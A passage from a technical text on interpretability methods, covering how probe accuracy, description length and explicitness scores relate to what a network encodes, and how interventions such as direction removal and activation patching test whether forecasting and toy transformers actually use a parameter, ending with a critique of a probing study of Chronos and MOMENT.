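For ELMo's layer 0, which represents words without their context, accuracy was misleading. A probe with two hidden layers reached 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's control tags, so its selectivity was negative. Yet the real tags took only 173 kilobits to send, compared with 302 for the control tags. When Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings, accuracy was higher for the control tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

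For a continuous parameter, the probe has to predict a distribution. The simplest choice is a normal distribution with mean $\hat\theta$ and a variance $v$ estimated from earlier data. Apart from a constant that depends on the chosen precision, sending one parameter value then costs

$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi v) + \frac{(\theta - \hat\theta)^2}{2v \ln 2}$$

bits. If $v$ matches the probe's held-out error at each layer, the average cost per series differs between two layers by half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their errors.

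Unlike usable information, description length includes fitting error. In an earlier example, the best linear probe left 20% of the variance unexplained at two layers, one with 768 directions of variation and the other with 100, so usable information is the same at both. With 1,000 training series, however, the errors were 0.86 and 0.22, which makes the code about 1 bit longer per series at the first layer. With 10,000 series, the difference shrinks to 0.05 bits. Usable information is the better measure for a researcher who cares about what a linear readout could achieve in principle, and description length is better for one who cares about how quickly a new readout could learn.

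### Loss–capacity curves

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, plot a probe's test loss against its capacity, for example the number of coefficients in a neural network or the depth of a decision tree. They summarise each curve with an explicitness score,

$$E = 1 - \frac{A}{\tfrac12(\kappa_T - \kappa_1)(\ell_b - \ell^*)}.$$

Here $A$ is the area between the curve and its lowest loss, $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_T$ are the smallest and largest capacities tested, $\ell_b$ is the loss from guessing the mean, and $\ell^*$ is the best possible loss. A score of 1 means the simplest probe did as well as any other.

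The earlier three-layer example, with $x^2$ plus noise as the target, shows how this works. Its layers held $x$, then both $x$ and $x^2$, then only whether $|x|$ exceeded 1. Measuring capacity by the highest power that the probe can use gives:

| Layer | Error, linear probe | Error, quadratic probe | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1 |

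Layer 1 has an explicitness of 0 because its avoidable error came entirely from the format. Layer 3 has an explicitness of 1 because no probe improves on the linear one, but a layer with no information would also score 1. Explicitness therefore has to appear next to the lowest loss.

The score also depends on the type of probe. On photographs of a robot arm, Eastwood and colleagues found that raw pixels and the features of a pretrained image network had the same explicitness score, 0.82, when the probes were neural networks. With random Fourier features, another type of nonlinear probe, the scores were 0.44 for the pixels and 0.58 for the pretrained features. The tie is probably due in part to how they measured a neural network's capacity. They counted only the coefficients it has beyond those of a linear probe, which leaves out the many coefficients that a linear probe on raw pixels already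 has.

### Linear and nonlinear probes on forecasting models

To test two levels of capacity, Yang and colleagues trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 or 256 units on the same inputs as the linear probe, at the layers where that probe had done best on validation data. They did this in all nine models for the two parameters with the lowest accessibility, and in TimesFM 3 for trend, where the score was unusually low.

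| Parameter | Median, linear | Median, nonlinear | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation frequency | 0.636 | 0.708 | 0.046 | 0.078 |
| Seasonal dependence | 0.890 | 0.919 | 0.029 | 0.115 |
| Trend slope, TimesFM 3 only | 0.372 | 0.363 | −0.010 | −0.010 |

(The median gain is the median of the nine differences, so it need not equal the difference between the medians.)

These are correlations relative to the posterior mean's, so the gains look smaller than they would in squared error. For seasonal dependence, a rise from 0.890 to 0.919 lowers the error from about 25% of the variance to 20%, if offset and scale are right, so the nonlinear probe removes a fifth of the linear probe's error. For frequency, a gain of 0.046 in the median lowers the error from about 61% to 55%, while the floor is about 2%.

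The small gain for frequency makes it unlikely that the probed vectors contain an accurate frequency in a simple nonlinear format that a network of this size could easily learn to read. The information may still be at positions that the probe does not read, or in a format that takes a larger network or more data to decode. The gains might also be larger at other layers, since Yang and colleagues chose layers that suited the linear probe.

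A small gain also does not show that the network, rather than the probe, did the computing. To check this, the researcher needs to train the same nonlinear probe on the raw series. If it recovers frequency nearly as well from the raw values, its score on the hidden states is poor evidence that the network computed anything.

A more flexible probe would not improve TimesFM 3's trend score, because the model's preprocessing removes steep slopes before they reach the probed states.

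### Why a linear probe can have high capacity

The longer the vector a linear probe reads, the more training targets it can memorise. With $d$ entries and a constant, it can usually match any $d+1$ targets exactly, including random ones. Yang and colleagues' joined vectors have up to 6,400 entries, so a probe on them could memorise 6,401 series, but the training set has 131,070, too many for it to memorise. On shuffled targets, an unpenalised probe of that size would explain only about 5% of the training variance, compared with over 90% if it were fitted to 7,000 series. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had about 46,000 coefficients, 1,024 for each of 45 tags, which helps explain how it learned 71% of the control tags.

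Training a probe on more data reduces memorisation but doesn't restrict what the probe can compute. A series of 256 steps has 32,640 products of values at two different steps. If a layer held all of them, a linear probe with enough data could recover $c(x)$, $k(x)$ or any other weighted sum of these products, even though the layer had computed nothing specific to the autoregressive coefficient.

Real hidden states are too small for this. In white noise, the 32,640 products are uncorrelated, and a vector with $d$ entries gives a linear probe at most $d$ independent combinations. Averaged over all reorderings and signs, the probe's R² for the control function $k(x)$ cannot exceed $d/32{,}640$, which is 2.4% for 768 entries and about 20% for 6,400. Autocorrelation makes many of the products nearly redundant, which can raise this limit, so measuring the control scores is better than relying on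 the bound. If a linear probe recovers $c(x)$ far better than the control functions, the hidden state preferentially encodes products of neighbouring values, and the size of the probe cannot explain the difference.

Eastwood and colleagues observed the effect of size in autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a vector and then reconstruct it. Vectors of 10 and 500 entries were almost equally informative with the best probe, but explicitness rose from 0.72 at 10 entries to 0.93 at 500, mainly because linear probes did much better on the longer vectors. Comparing a narrow layer with a wide one, or one position with six joined positions, can produce the same effect in a recoverability curve.

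To compare layers fairly, a researcher can give the probe the same number of input features at each layer. Hewitt and Liang restricted the rank of their linear probe's coefficient matrix, but this doesn't constrain a probe for a single parameter, whose matrix has only one row. The researcher can instead fit the probe to the first 10, 30, 100 and 300 principal components of each layer and plot the error against the number of components, which gives a loss–capacity curve made entirely of linear probes. These probes can miss a parameter that the layer stores along a direction with little variance, so the researcher should include the full vector as the last point.

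## Testing whether the network uses the parameter

To find out whether a network's output depends on a parameter, researchers have to change an input or a hidden state and measure how the output changes. Three interventions are common: removing the direction that the probe reads, replacing hidden states with those from another input, and comparing two inputs that differ only in the parameter.

### Removing the probe's direction

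The researcher runs the network up to the probed layer, subtracts the part of the hidden state $h$ that lies along the probe's coefficients $w$, and lets the remaining layers run on the result:

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

The original probe now gives the same output for every input. If the network performs much worse than it does with a random direction removed, something along $w$ mattered. If performance barely changes, the later layers did not need that direction.

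Neither result necessarily shows whether the network uses the parameter. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, $\theta + z$ and $z$, where $\theta$ is the parameter and $z$ is unrelated to it, both with mean 0 and variance 1. The probe subtracts the second entry from the first and recovers $\theta$ exactly. Removing the probe's direction leaves both entries equal to $z + \theta/2$. A new linear probe can still predict $\theta$ with an R² of 0.2, while the R² for $z$ drops from 1 to 0.8. Some information about $\theta$ therefore remains, and a drop in performance might come from the lost information about $z$.

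The erasure method from *LEACE* avoids both problems in this example. It subtracts the probe's prediction only from the first entry, the one that covaries with $\theta$, and the result is $(z, z)$. With any method, refitting a probe afterwards shows how much of the parameter is still linearly accessible.

The formula also sets the component along $w$ to zero. If the component's average on normal inputs is far from zero, the edited states are unlike any that the later layers normally receive. Setting the component to its average instead reduces this risk.

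### Depth and distance in bracket sequences

Sharma and colleagues removed probe directions from small two-layer transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one that is still open. In four harder versions of the task, with more bracket types, deeper nesting or both, a ridge probe on the last block's output predicted depth (the number of open brackets) with an R² of 0.71 to 0.89. Removing the probe's direction did not lower the network's accuracy on closing brackets at least 10 positions after their opening brackets.

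The researchers also probed for the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting defines. This probe reads several directions at once, so they removed sets of directions of increasing size and compared the loss of accuracy with that from random sets:

| Directions removed, out of 64 | Loss, probe's directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
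| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

The random removals show that the network's predictions depend on these hidden states, so the near-zero losses in the first three rows do not come from an insensitive test. However, the distance probe's predictions correlated at only 0.35 with the true distances, so the directions it found may miss much of what the network encodes about distance.

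In a different intervention, Sharma and colleagues blocked each closing bracket's attention to its matching opening bracket in the second layer. Accuracy in the harder versions fell by 0.967, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random link.

The results for depth and distance are weaker evidence of non-use than they seem. The probes read the output of the last block, after every attention step, so removing their directions there cannot show whether attention used depth or distance earlier. When the researchers instead removed the probe's directions from the vectors that determine the second layer's attention weights, the weight on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. However, they give no figures for removing random directions in this test, so the result does not show that distance in particular caused the drop.

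The other reason is the choice of output. Accuracy on closing brackets depends on remembering the bracket's type, which does not require knowing the depth. But the generator always closes a bracket at the maximum depth and can end a sequence only at depth zero, so depth affects which token comes next. A test of how well the network predicts those two events could have found an effect that closing-bracket accuracy does not measure.

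### Replacing hidden states with those from another input

Activation patching uses two inputs, a source and a donor. The researcher runs the network on the donor and saves a hidden state, then runs it on the source and replaces the state at the same layer and position with the saved one. If the output changes from the source's answer to the donor's, the saved state carries information that determines the answer. This test is more specific than a removal, which can only make the output worse in some unspecified way.

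Inserting a state from the donor input transfers everything the state encodes about that input, so the two inputs should differ only in the parameter. Otherwise, the researcher cannot tell which difference changed the output.

Patching part of a vector can also create states that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with hidden states that all lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. All three common intervention methods they tested produced states that differed from natural ones by more than natural states differ from each other. Such a shift is harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect the later layers, but it can be misleading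 if it activates a pathway that is inactive on normal inputs.

For example, suppose the hidden state is $(\theta, 0)$ for every normal input and the output depends only on the second entry, so the network does not use $\theta$. A researcher patches along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$ from a donor whose parameter is larger by $\delta$. The patched state is $(\theta + \delta/2,\ \delta/2)$, and the output changes in proportion to $\delta$. This change comes entirely from the second entry, which is normally zero, but it makes the network appear to use $\theta$. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that Makelov and colleagues showed patching can succeed through a dormant pathway like this, and that Wu and colleagues dispute how common it is.

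### What the output positions read in the base-digit network

Darade and Thorat used patching to test whether their network passes on a quotient that a probe can read. The network receives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, in that order, so the hidden states at the digit-position token can contain information about all three. Linear probes recover the quotient $N/B^D$ from these states, but mostly do so just as well before training.

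They first blocked the output positions from reading the digit-position token. Doing this in all ten layers reduced accuracy from 99.8% to 32.1%. Blocking only layers 4 to 9 (counting from 0) made almost no difference. Blocking layers 2 to 9 reduced it to 91.0%, and also blocking layer 1 reduced it to 35.1%. The network therefore relies mainly on reads in the early layers. This doesn't show what it reads, because the quotient is already decodable in those layers.

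To find out, Darade and Thorat patched what the output positions read from the digit-position token. An output position reads another position through two vectors computed from that position's hidden state: a key, which affects how much attention the position gets, and a value, which is the content passed on. For each question that the network answered correctly, they chose three donors with different answers, each differing from the source in only one of the three inputs. They then replaced the digit-position token's keys and values with a donor's at every layer, but only for the output positions. Everything else still came from the source.

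| Donor differs in | Source's answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number, $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| Base, $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| Digit position, $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

For example, a source with $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$ has a quotient of 15.94 and an answer of 15. A donor with $N = 100$ and the same $B$ and $D$ has a quotient of 6.25 and an answer of 6. If the output positions took the quotient from the digit-position token, the patch should change the answer to 6, but in this experiment such patches never changed the source's answer. The output positions get $D$ from this token and must get $N$ and $B$ from elsewhere.

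A separate search for the attention links that the network needs supports the same conclusion. Accuracy was still 93.4% with about 20% of the candidate links kept, and those links carried $N$, $B$ and $D$ to the output positions mostly by separate routes.

### Changing one parameter in a matched pair

A researcher with a generator can also intervene on the input. Yang and colleagues generate two series with the same noise and the same settings except for one parameter. They run both through the forecasting model, subtract one forecast from the other, and compare the result with the difference between the two true futures. If the future contains random shocks that no model could predict, they set those shocks to zero.

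They subtract each difference's average over the 16-step forecast, then fit the model's difference to the reference difference by least squares. The score is the fitted coefficient. If a trend's slope is increased by 0.02 per step, the reference difference rises by 0.30 from the first forecast step to the last. A model whose difference rises by 0.15 along a straight line scores 0.5, and one whose difference falls by 0.15 along a straight line scores −0.5.

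Even an ideal forecaster may score below 1, because noise hides part of the parameter change. Yang and colleagues therefore divide the network's score by the best score possible for a forecaster who knows the law and the nuisance variables. That best score is 0.76 for the autoregressive coefficient and almost 1 for trend slope.

Both inputs are ordinary series, so this test doesn't create unnatural hidden states. But it measures the parameter's effect on the whole forecasting system, including steps outside the network's layers. Chronos-2, for example, undoes its scaling by multiplying the network's output by the standard deviation of the original series. A steeper trend increases that standard deviation, so the forecast changes even if the network's output does not. In one analysis of Chronos-2, the total trend response was 0.92, of which 0.39 came from the network's response to the scaled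 series and 0.53 from the change of scale.

### High accessibility with weak or reversed responses

The main comparison covers seven parameters and nine models, or 63 combinations. The table gives the range across models for each parameter.

| Parameter | Accessibility | Forecast response |
|---|---|---|
| Trend slope | 0.37–1.00 | −0.82–1.01 |
| Oscillation frequency | 0.49–0.80 | 0.03–0.64 |
| Autoregressive coefficient | 0.90–0.97 | 0.24–0.85 |
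| Growth rate | 0.99 | −1.02–2.33 |
| Damping rate | 0.93–1.00 | 0.04–1.15 |
| Seasonal dependence | 0.63–0.93 | −0.01–0.71 |
| Pulse width | 0.98–0.99 | 0.06–0.62 |

Accessibility is above 0.95 in 42 of the 63 combinations, but the median response across all 63 is only 0.46. Among those 42, the median is about 0.61, and 20 have a response below 0.5, including five where the response is in the wrong direction.

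Time-MoE, TTM-R2 and Timer-XL tend to forecast a fall after a rising trend and a rise after a falling one, so their forecasts depend on the slope even though they respond in the wrong direction. The test measures whether a model responds correctly, which is stricter than measuring whether it uses the parameter at all. A response near zero, such as Moirai's 0.12 for trend, is closer to what we would expect from a model that doesn't use the parameter.

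TimesFM 2.5 shows most directly why a recoverability curve cannot predict the response. Its two output stages share the same layers, but one is trained to forecast the median and the other the mean. The median stage has a trend response of 0.92 and the mean stage 0.65, although any probe on the shared layers has the same error for both.

Poor forecasting does not fully explain the weak responses either. The model's ordinary forecasts beat a simple baseline on validation data in 49 of the combinations. The median response in this group was 0.64 before division by the ideal forecaster's score, and five responses were negative.

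Yang and colleagues remove the average level before scoring the response, which makes the models look worse than they would if the level counted. Scored this way, the median error is 1.06 times the size of the reference change, slightly worse than the 1.00 of a forecast that did not change at all. With the level included, the median error is 0.54, and the median response before normalisation doubles from 0.42 to 0.84. Most models therefore shift the level by roughly the right amount but get the change in shape badly wrong.

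### Edits that produce the right forecast

A weak response could mean that the hidden state has no way of producing the right forecast change, or that changing the input does not move the hidden state in a direction that does so. To distinguish the two, Yang and colleagues calculated the edit that each hidden state would need. They started with the Jacobian $J$, a matrix of how much each forecast value changes for a small change in each entry of the hidden state. The edit $v$ then minimises

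$$\lVert Jv - \Delta y\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert v\rVert^2,$$

where $\Delta y$ is the reference change in the forecast and $\lambda$ keeps the edit small. The Jacobian is only accurate for small changes, so they added a scaled-down version of $v$ to the hidden state and ran the rest of the network. In all 63 combinations they found a layer where this worked. The median response, per unit of edit, was 1.00, with an error of 0.06.

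The existence of such edits is little evidence that the network uses the parameter. The forecast has only 16 values, while the edited hidden states have between 1,536 and 196,608 entries, so edits can produce almost any small change in the forecast. Yang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the targets, so that each series had to produce the forecast change meant for another series. In 51 of the 63 combinations, the shuffled edits needed the same number of shared directions as the correct ones.

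They then measured how the hidden state moves when the parameter in the input changes. The median cosine between this movement and the required edit was 0.028, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. About 99.6% of the movement's squared length lay in directions that, according to the Jacobian, do not affect the forecast.

The low cosine alone does not show that the forecast responded wrongly, because movement in directions that the forecast ignores lowers the cosine, and the required edit contains no such movement. Suppose the forecast depends only on the first entry of a two-entry hidden state, and that entry should rise by 1. The required edit is $(1, 0)$. An input change that moves the state by $(1, 15)$ produces exactly the right forecast, yet its cosine with the edit is 0.07. The forecast change that the Jacobian predicts from the actual movement is a better measure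 of the shortfall. By that measure, the median response was 0.28, so the input changes moved the states too little in the directions that affect the forecast.

In a smaller test on 16 combinations, moving the hidden state along a direction derived from the probe gave a median response of just 0.03, compared with 0.59 for edits that a linear readout had learned to predict from the hidden state. A direction can be good for reading a parameter but poor for changing it. In the earlier example with entries $\theta + z$ and $z$, raising $\theta$ changes only the first entry, but moving along the probe's coefficients also lowers the second.

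Editing hidden states can also change which parts of the network run. Time-MoE sends each position through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The edits for trend slope switched experts in 49% to 97% of pairs, depending on the layer. The response ranged from 0.67 to 0.92 when experts could switch, and from 0.89 to 0.98 with the choice of experts held fixed.

### Evidence that probe scores can track use

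Where accessibility differs between models, it helps predict their responses. When Yang and colleagues ranked the nine models by accessibility and by forecast response, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.92 for oscillation frequency and 0.82 for seasonal dependence, the parameters on which accessibility varies most. But all nine models score 0.99 on growth rate, for example, so accessibility cannot explain why their responses range from −1.02 to 2.33.

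These correlations come from only nine models, and a generally better model could do well on both measures without using the direction the probe reads. Even the best responses for these two parameters, 0.64 and 0.71, fall well short of the reference. A researcher choosing between models could still reasonably treat a large difference in accessibility as a hint about which will respond better.

Kantamneni and colleagues found stronger evidence that transformers trained on $y = wx$ use $w$. They ran the probe in reverse, predicting the hidden state from $w$ and $w^2$. They then replaced the real hidden state with the one predicted for $w = 0.5$, whatever the series' true coefficient, and divided the network's output by $x$ to see which coefficient the network was now applying.

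The intervention moved the coefficient to 0.5 as intended in 4 of the 25 transformers, partly worked in 5, and failed in the other 16. In two of the five partial successes, the outputs implied both 0.5 and −0.5, which makes sense if the network encodes $w^2$ and so loses the sign.

The four successes are convincing because the inserted state depended only on $w$ and the output moved to a value chosen in advance. The 16 failures are ambiguous. Some of the smaller networks did not appear to encode $w$ at all. In others, the replacement may have deleted something else the network needed, since the inserted state keeps only what $w$ can explain. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Math?*, an earlier write-up of the experiment, Kantamneni, Kim and colleagues point to two four-layer networks in which $w$ explains the same share of the hidden state's variance. The intervention worked considerably better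 in one than in the other.

Interventions can help choose between several decodable quantities, as Kantamneni and colleagues showed in a study of oscillators. They considered three numerical methods for predicting an undamped oscillator's next position and velocity, each with its own intermediate matrix. Linear probes decoded all three matrices, with best R² values of 0.66, 0.67 and 0.84. The researchers then replaced hidden states with ones reconstructed from each matrix. With the matrix exponential, which gives the next position and velocity exactly, 18 of 25 transformers still did better than guessing the mean, compared with 11 for each of the other two matrices.

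They also rebuilt the states with a different oscillation frequency or time step and compared the predictions with those for an oscillator that really had the new values. The matrix exponential again gave the smallest errors. They suspect that the other two matrices can be decoded only as by-products, because probes for those matrices scored similarly on artificial hidden states built from the matrix exponential alone. They do not report interventions for damped oscillators, where the probes also did worse.

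### When an intervention has no effect

An intervention tests one route through the network, but the parameter may reach the output by another. In TimesFM 3, for example, the straight-line subtraction lets the slopes of strongly trending series bypass the transformer. Removing the slope's direction from the transformer's hidden states would have little effect on the forecasts for those series, even though the model's trend response of 1.01 is the best of the nine.

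A network may also have more than one copy of the same information. Sharma and colleagues trained four networks to choose a singular or plural verb to match the subject. In three of them, blocking the verb position from reading the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, the network could still get the information through the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when they blocked both layers. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* lists a related complication called self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for the damage. In either case, intervening on one component can have no effect even though the network normally uses that component.

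Darade and Thorat conclude only that the output positions do not take the quotient from the digit-position token. Those positions receive $N$, $B$ and $D$ by separate routes, and the division could still happen there. The researchers did not investigate whether it does.

A report of a null result should therefore name the layer, the positions, the direction removed or replaced, and the output measured. Intervening on several layers at once tests for backup routes. It also helps to include a change that should affect the output. In the base-digit study, donors with a different $D$ changed the answer almost every time, so a faulty patching procedure cannot explain why changing $N$ or $B$ had no effect.

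## Judging a published study of Chronos and MOMENT

Pandey and colleagues presented their study of Chronos and MOMENT at a 2025 workshop on time-series foundation models. The paper is short, but it gives the generating equations and the probing procedure, so a reader can work out what each conclusion is based on.

| Concept | How the series is generated | Parameters | Standardised beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
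| Autoregression | $\phi$ times the previous value, plus noise | $\phi$ | Yes |
| Trend | $\beta t$ plus noise | $\beta$ | Yes |
| Sum of sinusoids | One or more sine waves plus noise | Frequencies | Yes |
| Time-warped sinusoid | One sine wave on a stretched time axis, plus noise | Frequency | Yes |
| Level shift | Noise with a jump of $\Delta$ at time $\tau$ | $\Delta$, $\tau$ | No |
| Random walk | Previous value plus $\mu$ plus noise | $\mu$ | No |
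| Variance shift | Noise whose standard deviation changes at time $\tau$ | $\tau$, two standard deviations | No |

The researchers left the last three types unscaled because the size of the values carries the signal. The mean squared error on the held-out 20% of series is in each parameter's own units. The researchers refer readers to their code for the parameter ranges and do not state the number of series or how they pooled positions.

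The study concludes that the models capture most concepts by about the second layer, that variance shifts continue to get easier to recover in deeper layers, and that frequency and time-warping are the hardest to recover. It also finds that a linear probe recovers every concept better from Chronos than from MOMENT, and it draws conclusions about mixtures of concepts.

### Most concepts by the second layer

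If a curve levels off at layer 2, a linear probe does about as well there as on any later layer. This is true whatever the units, because the comparison is between layers for the same parameter. But a raw error that looks low because of the parameter's units may be no better than guessing the mean. Dividing each curve by its parameter's variance would show whether the probes did better than that.

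Even a low relative error would be hard to interpret for trends, because standardising a series makes steep slopes nearly indistinguishable. The probe may infer the slope from the noise level instead. Leaving the level shifts unscaled does not avoid this problem, since both models rescale their inputs. With noise of standard deviation 1 and a jump halfway through the series, standardisation turns a jump of 5 into 1.86 and a jump of 10 into 1.96. Wiliński and colleagues found no specific location where MOMENT distinguishes series of different amplitudes, and suggest input normalisation as the reason. Varying the noise level independently of the slope or jump would prevent the probe from inferring either one from the noise. If the error then rose towards the parameter's variance, the original low error would have depended on the noise level.

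The study has no raw-input or untrained baseline. MOMENT's layers are numbered from 0 to 12 in the plots, so layer 0 is probably the embedding, which is only a partial substitute for the raw series. MOMENT reads patches of eight values, and if the researchers averaged over patches, layer 0 amounts to a single average patch. For a 256-step trend, a slope estimated from that patch has about 1,000 times the variance of the least-squares slope from the whole series. The probe error could therefore fall steeply over the first two layers just because the network combines information across patches, even though a linear regression on the raw series would have recovered the slope.

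An untrained network might show much of the same fall in probe error. Mavani and colleagues compared linear probes on MOMENT, on a randomly initialised copy, and on six summary statistics, using measurements from computer systems. When the probes predicted whether a series had a short or medium sampling interval, the F1 score was 0.63 for MOMENT, 0.56 for the untrained copy and 0.40 for the statistics. About two thirds of MOMENT's advantage over the statistics was present without training, and the share was similar for two other labels. These labels are categories, not generative parameters, so the share could be different for a slope. If probe error also levelled off by layer 2 in untrained copies of Chronos and MOMENT, the result would reflect the models' architecture rather than what they learned.

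Later work supports the claim that trend slope and the autoregressive coefficient can be recovered from early layers. Yang and colleagues found that probe accuracy for both was close to its maximum by the second layer in eight of nine models, including Chronos-2 but not MOMENT. The autoregressive result is stronger evidence that the network processes the input, because a linear probe on the raw series cannot recover any information about that coefficient.

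The plateau after layer 2 is unsurprising. Wiliński and colleagues found blocks of neighbouring layers with very similar hidden states in the large versions of Chronos, MOMENT and Moirai. MOMENT forecast about as well after they removed the inner layers of these blocks and fine-tuned it. *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* also reports that every model tested could tolerate the removal of entire layers.

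### Variance shifts in deeper layers

Variance shifts probably need more processing. Flipping the sign of a series does not change when its variance shifts, so a linear probe on the raw values cannot find the time of the shift. The network has to compute something like the squares of the values and relate them to their positions before an average over positions can contain the time.

The reported evidence is harder to assess because the main plot has only one curve per concept, although a variance shift has a change time and two standard deviations. If the curve sums their errors, the change-time error probably dominates, as in the earlier level-shift example. In the abstract, Pandey and colleagues list level shifts among the patterns that early layers capture, but "change-time signals" among those that deeper layers encode. A level shift also has a change time, so readers need a separate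 curve for each parameter.

The claim would be much stronger if the error for the change time still fell with depth when the probe had more training series, and did not fall in an untrained copy of the model. If the fall disappeared with more data, the improvement at later layers would have been a reduction in fitting error. Yang and colleagues' thirteen laws do not include a variance shift, so their study cannot settle the question.

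### Frequency and time-warping

Comparing raw errors between parameters is normally unsafe because their variances can differ, but here it may understate the difference. A frequency spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 cycles per step has a variance of 0.021, while an autoregressive coefficient spread evenly between −0.9 and 0.9 has a variance of 0.27. If frequency had the higher raw error with these ranges, its error divided by its variance would be at least 13 times the coefficient's.

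A more serious problem is deciding which frequency the probe should predict when a series contains several sine waves. Suppose there are $k$ waves, with frequencies and amplitudes from the same distributions, and the target is the frequency of the wave the generator drew first. Nothing in the series identifies that wave, so even a method that measured every frequency perfectly could do no better than predict their average. Its R² could not exceed $1/k$, which is 0.5 for two waves and 0.33 for three.

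Pandey and colleagues do not specify how they order the frequencies. Sorting them, or predicting only the frequency of the strongest wave, would remove the ambiguity. If the error then fell sharply, much of the apparent difficulty would have come from the labels.

Each time-warped series has only one base frequency. The warp stretches some cycles and compresses others but doesn't change how many there are, so the frequency can still be recovered in principle. Counting cycles in the raw series would give a simple reference. If the count were much more accurate than the probes, noise in the data could not explain the high probe error.

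Later work found the same difficulty with frequency only under some conditions. Yang and colleagues found frequency hard to recover when the data covered a wide range of periods with heavy noise, but easy to recover from a single, much cleaner tone of two to eight cycles. The difficulty therefore does not show that forecasting models in general represent frequency poorly.

### Chronos against MOMENT

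Pandey and colleagues support their comparison of the two models partly with UMAP plots, which show high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane, placed to keep near neighbours together where possible. They report that Chronos's plots look better organised than MOMENT's and that well-ordered plots go with low probe errors. The plots and the probes use the same pooled vectors, so the plots are not independent evidence.

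UMAP can also make a parameter look more or less readable than it is to a linear probe. If a layer stores the parameter along a direction with little variance, other properties determine which points are neighbours, and the parameter looks scrambled even if a linear probe can read it perfectly. The plot looks well ordered when the hidden states trace a circle as the parameter increases, but a linear probe then recovers the parameter only partly. The appendix plots show layers 0, 3 and 6 of Chronos and layers 0, 6 and 12 of MOMENT, so they can't confirm what happens at layer 2 either.

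The probe errors are better evidence, but they may reflect the models' different widths. The layer numbers match the small version of Chronos, whose hidden states have 512 entries, and the base version of MOMENT, whose hidden states have 768. With 1,000 series per concept, 800 would be available for training. Under the earlier formula for ordinary least squares, fitting error would then multiply the best achievable linear error by 2.8 for Chronos and by 26 for MOMENT. With 10,000 series, the factors would be 1.07 and 1.11. Without the sample size, a reader can't tell how much of the gap between the models comes from width.

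The models also receive different inputs. Chronos assigns each value to one of a fixed set of tokens, each with its own vector. If the researchers averaged over positions, Chronos's layer 0 reflects how often each token occurs, so a linear probe can recover properties such as the spread of the scaled values before any attention. MOMENT embeds its patches linearly, so its average at layer 0 contains only the average patch.

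Chronos and MOMENT were also pretrained differently, Chronos to forecast and MOMENT to fill in missing stretches. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* reports that patch size, embedding and training objective each influence how such models behave. Chronos and MOMENT differ in all three, so comparing them cannot show which one matters. *Aionoscope* treats its scores as describing a model together with its readout, not as a ranking of encoders, and it is sensible to treat this result the same way.

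A fairer comparison would use R², the same number of principal components for each model, and enough series to make fitting error negligible. If Chronos still did better under several pooling methods, the claim would hold for these two released models. If the order changed with the pooling method, the original result would mostly reflect the readout.

### Probes trained on one concept and tested on mixtures

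Pandey and colleagues trained probes on series with a single concept and planned to apply them, without refitting, to series that mix two. In the abstract, they write that probe performance degrades on mixtures, "revealing interference between concepts". They say they report the error on mixtures at each layer, but no passage or caption in the paper gives these errors. The composition results they describe come from other experiments.

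Even if the errors did rise, interference would not be the only explanation. Suppose that a layer combines concepts perfectly additively, so that the hidden state for a mixture is $h_1 + h_2$, the sum of the hidden states for its two components. A probe trained on the first concept then outputs

$$w\cdot(h_1+h_2)+b = (w\cdot h_1+b) + w\cdot h_2.$$

The bracketed part is the probe's usual prediction. The last term is an error from the second concept, and the probe could not learn to avoid it because its training series never contained that concept.

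For example, let $h_1 = (\theta, 0)$ and $h_2 = (z, z)$, where $\theta$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and $z$ is independent of $\theta$ with mean 2 and variance 1. The original probe reads the first entry. On the mixture $h_1 + h_2$, it outputs $\theta + z$, and its mean squared error is 5, five times the error from always guessing the mean of $\theta$. A probe refitted on mixtures subtracts the second entry from the first and recovers $\theta$ exactly.

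Mavani and colleagues found a similar failure. They trained a probe on Toto's hidden states to predict how strongly a group of series would shift in the same direction, then applied it unchanged to two outside datasets, where R² was negative. They point out that only a refitted probe could show whether Toto's hidden states lack this information for the new series.

Mixing can also remove information from the series itself. In one construction, Pandey and colleagues replace the middle of the series, about 40% of it on average, with a second concept and adjust the level of the later segments to keep the series continuous. If the first concept is a level shift and the jump falls in the replaced part, this adjustment cancels the jump, and the size of the jump can't be recovered from the mixture.

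The study's other construction adds two series together. A trend with slope $\beta$ plus a random walk with drift $\mu$ has an average slope of $\beta + \mu$, and $\beta$ and $\mu$ cannot be separated using the data alone. If $\beta$ and $\mu$ are drawn independently from the same distribution, no estimate of either can have an R² above 0.5.

A researcher who measures three errors on the mixtures can distinguish these explanations:

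| Original probe | Refitted probe | Error floor | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | The data shifted, but the parameter is still linearly accessible |
| High | High | High | The mixture itself hides the parameter |
| High | High | Low | The parameter is less accessible in mixtures, as interference would predict |

The third explanation also requires enough training data to rule out fitting error.

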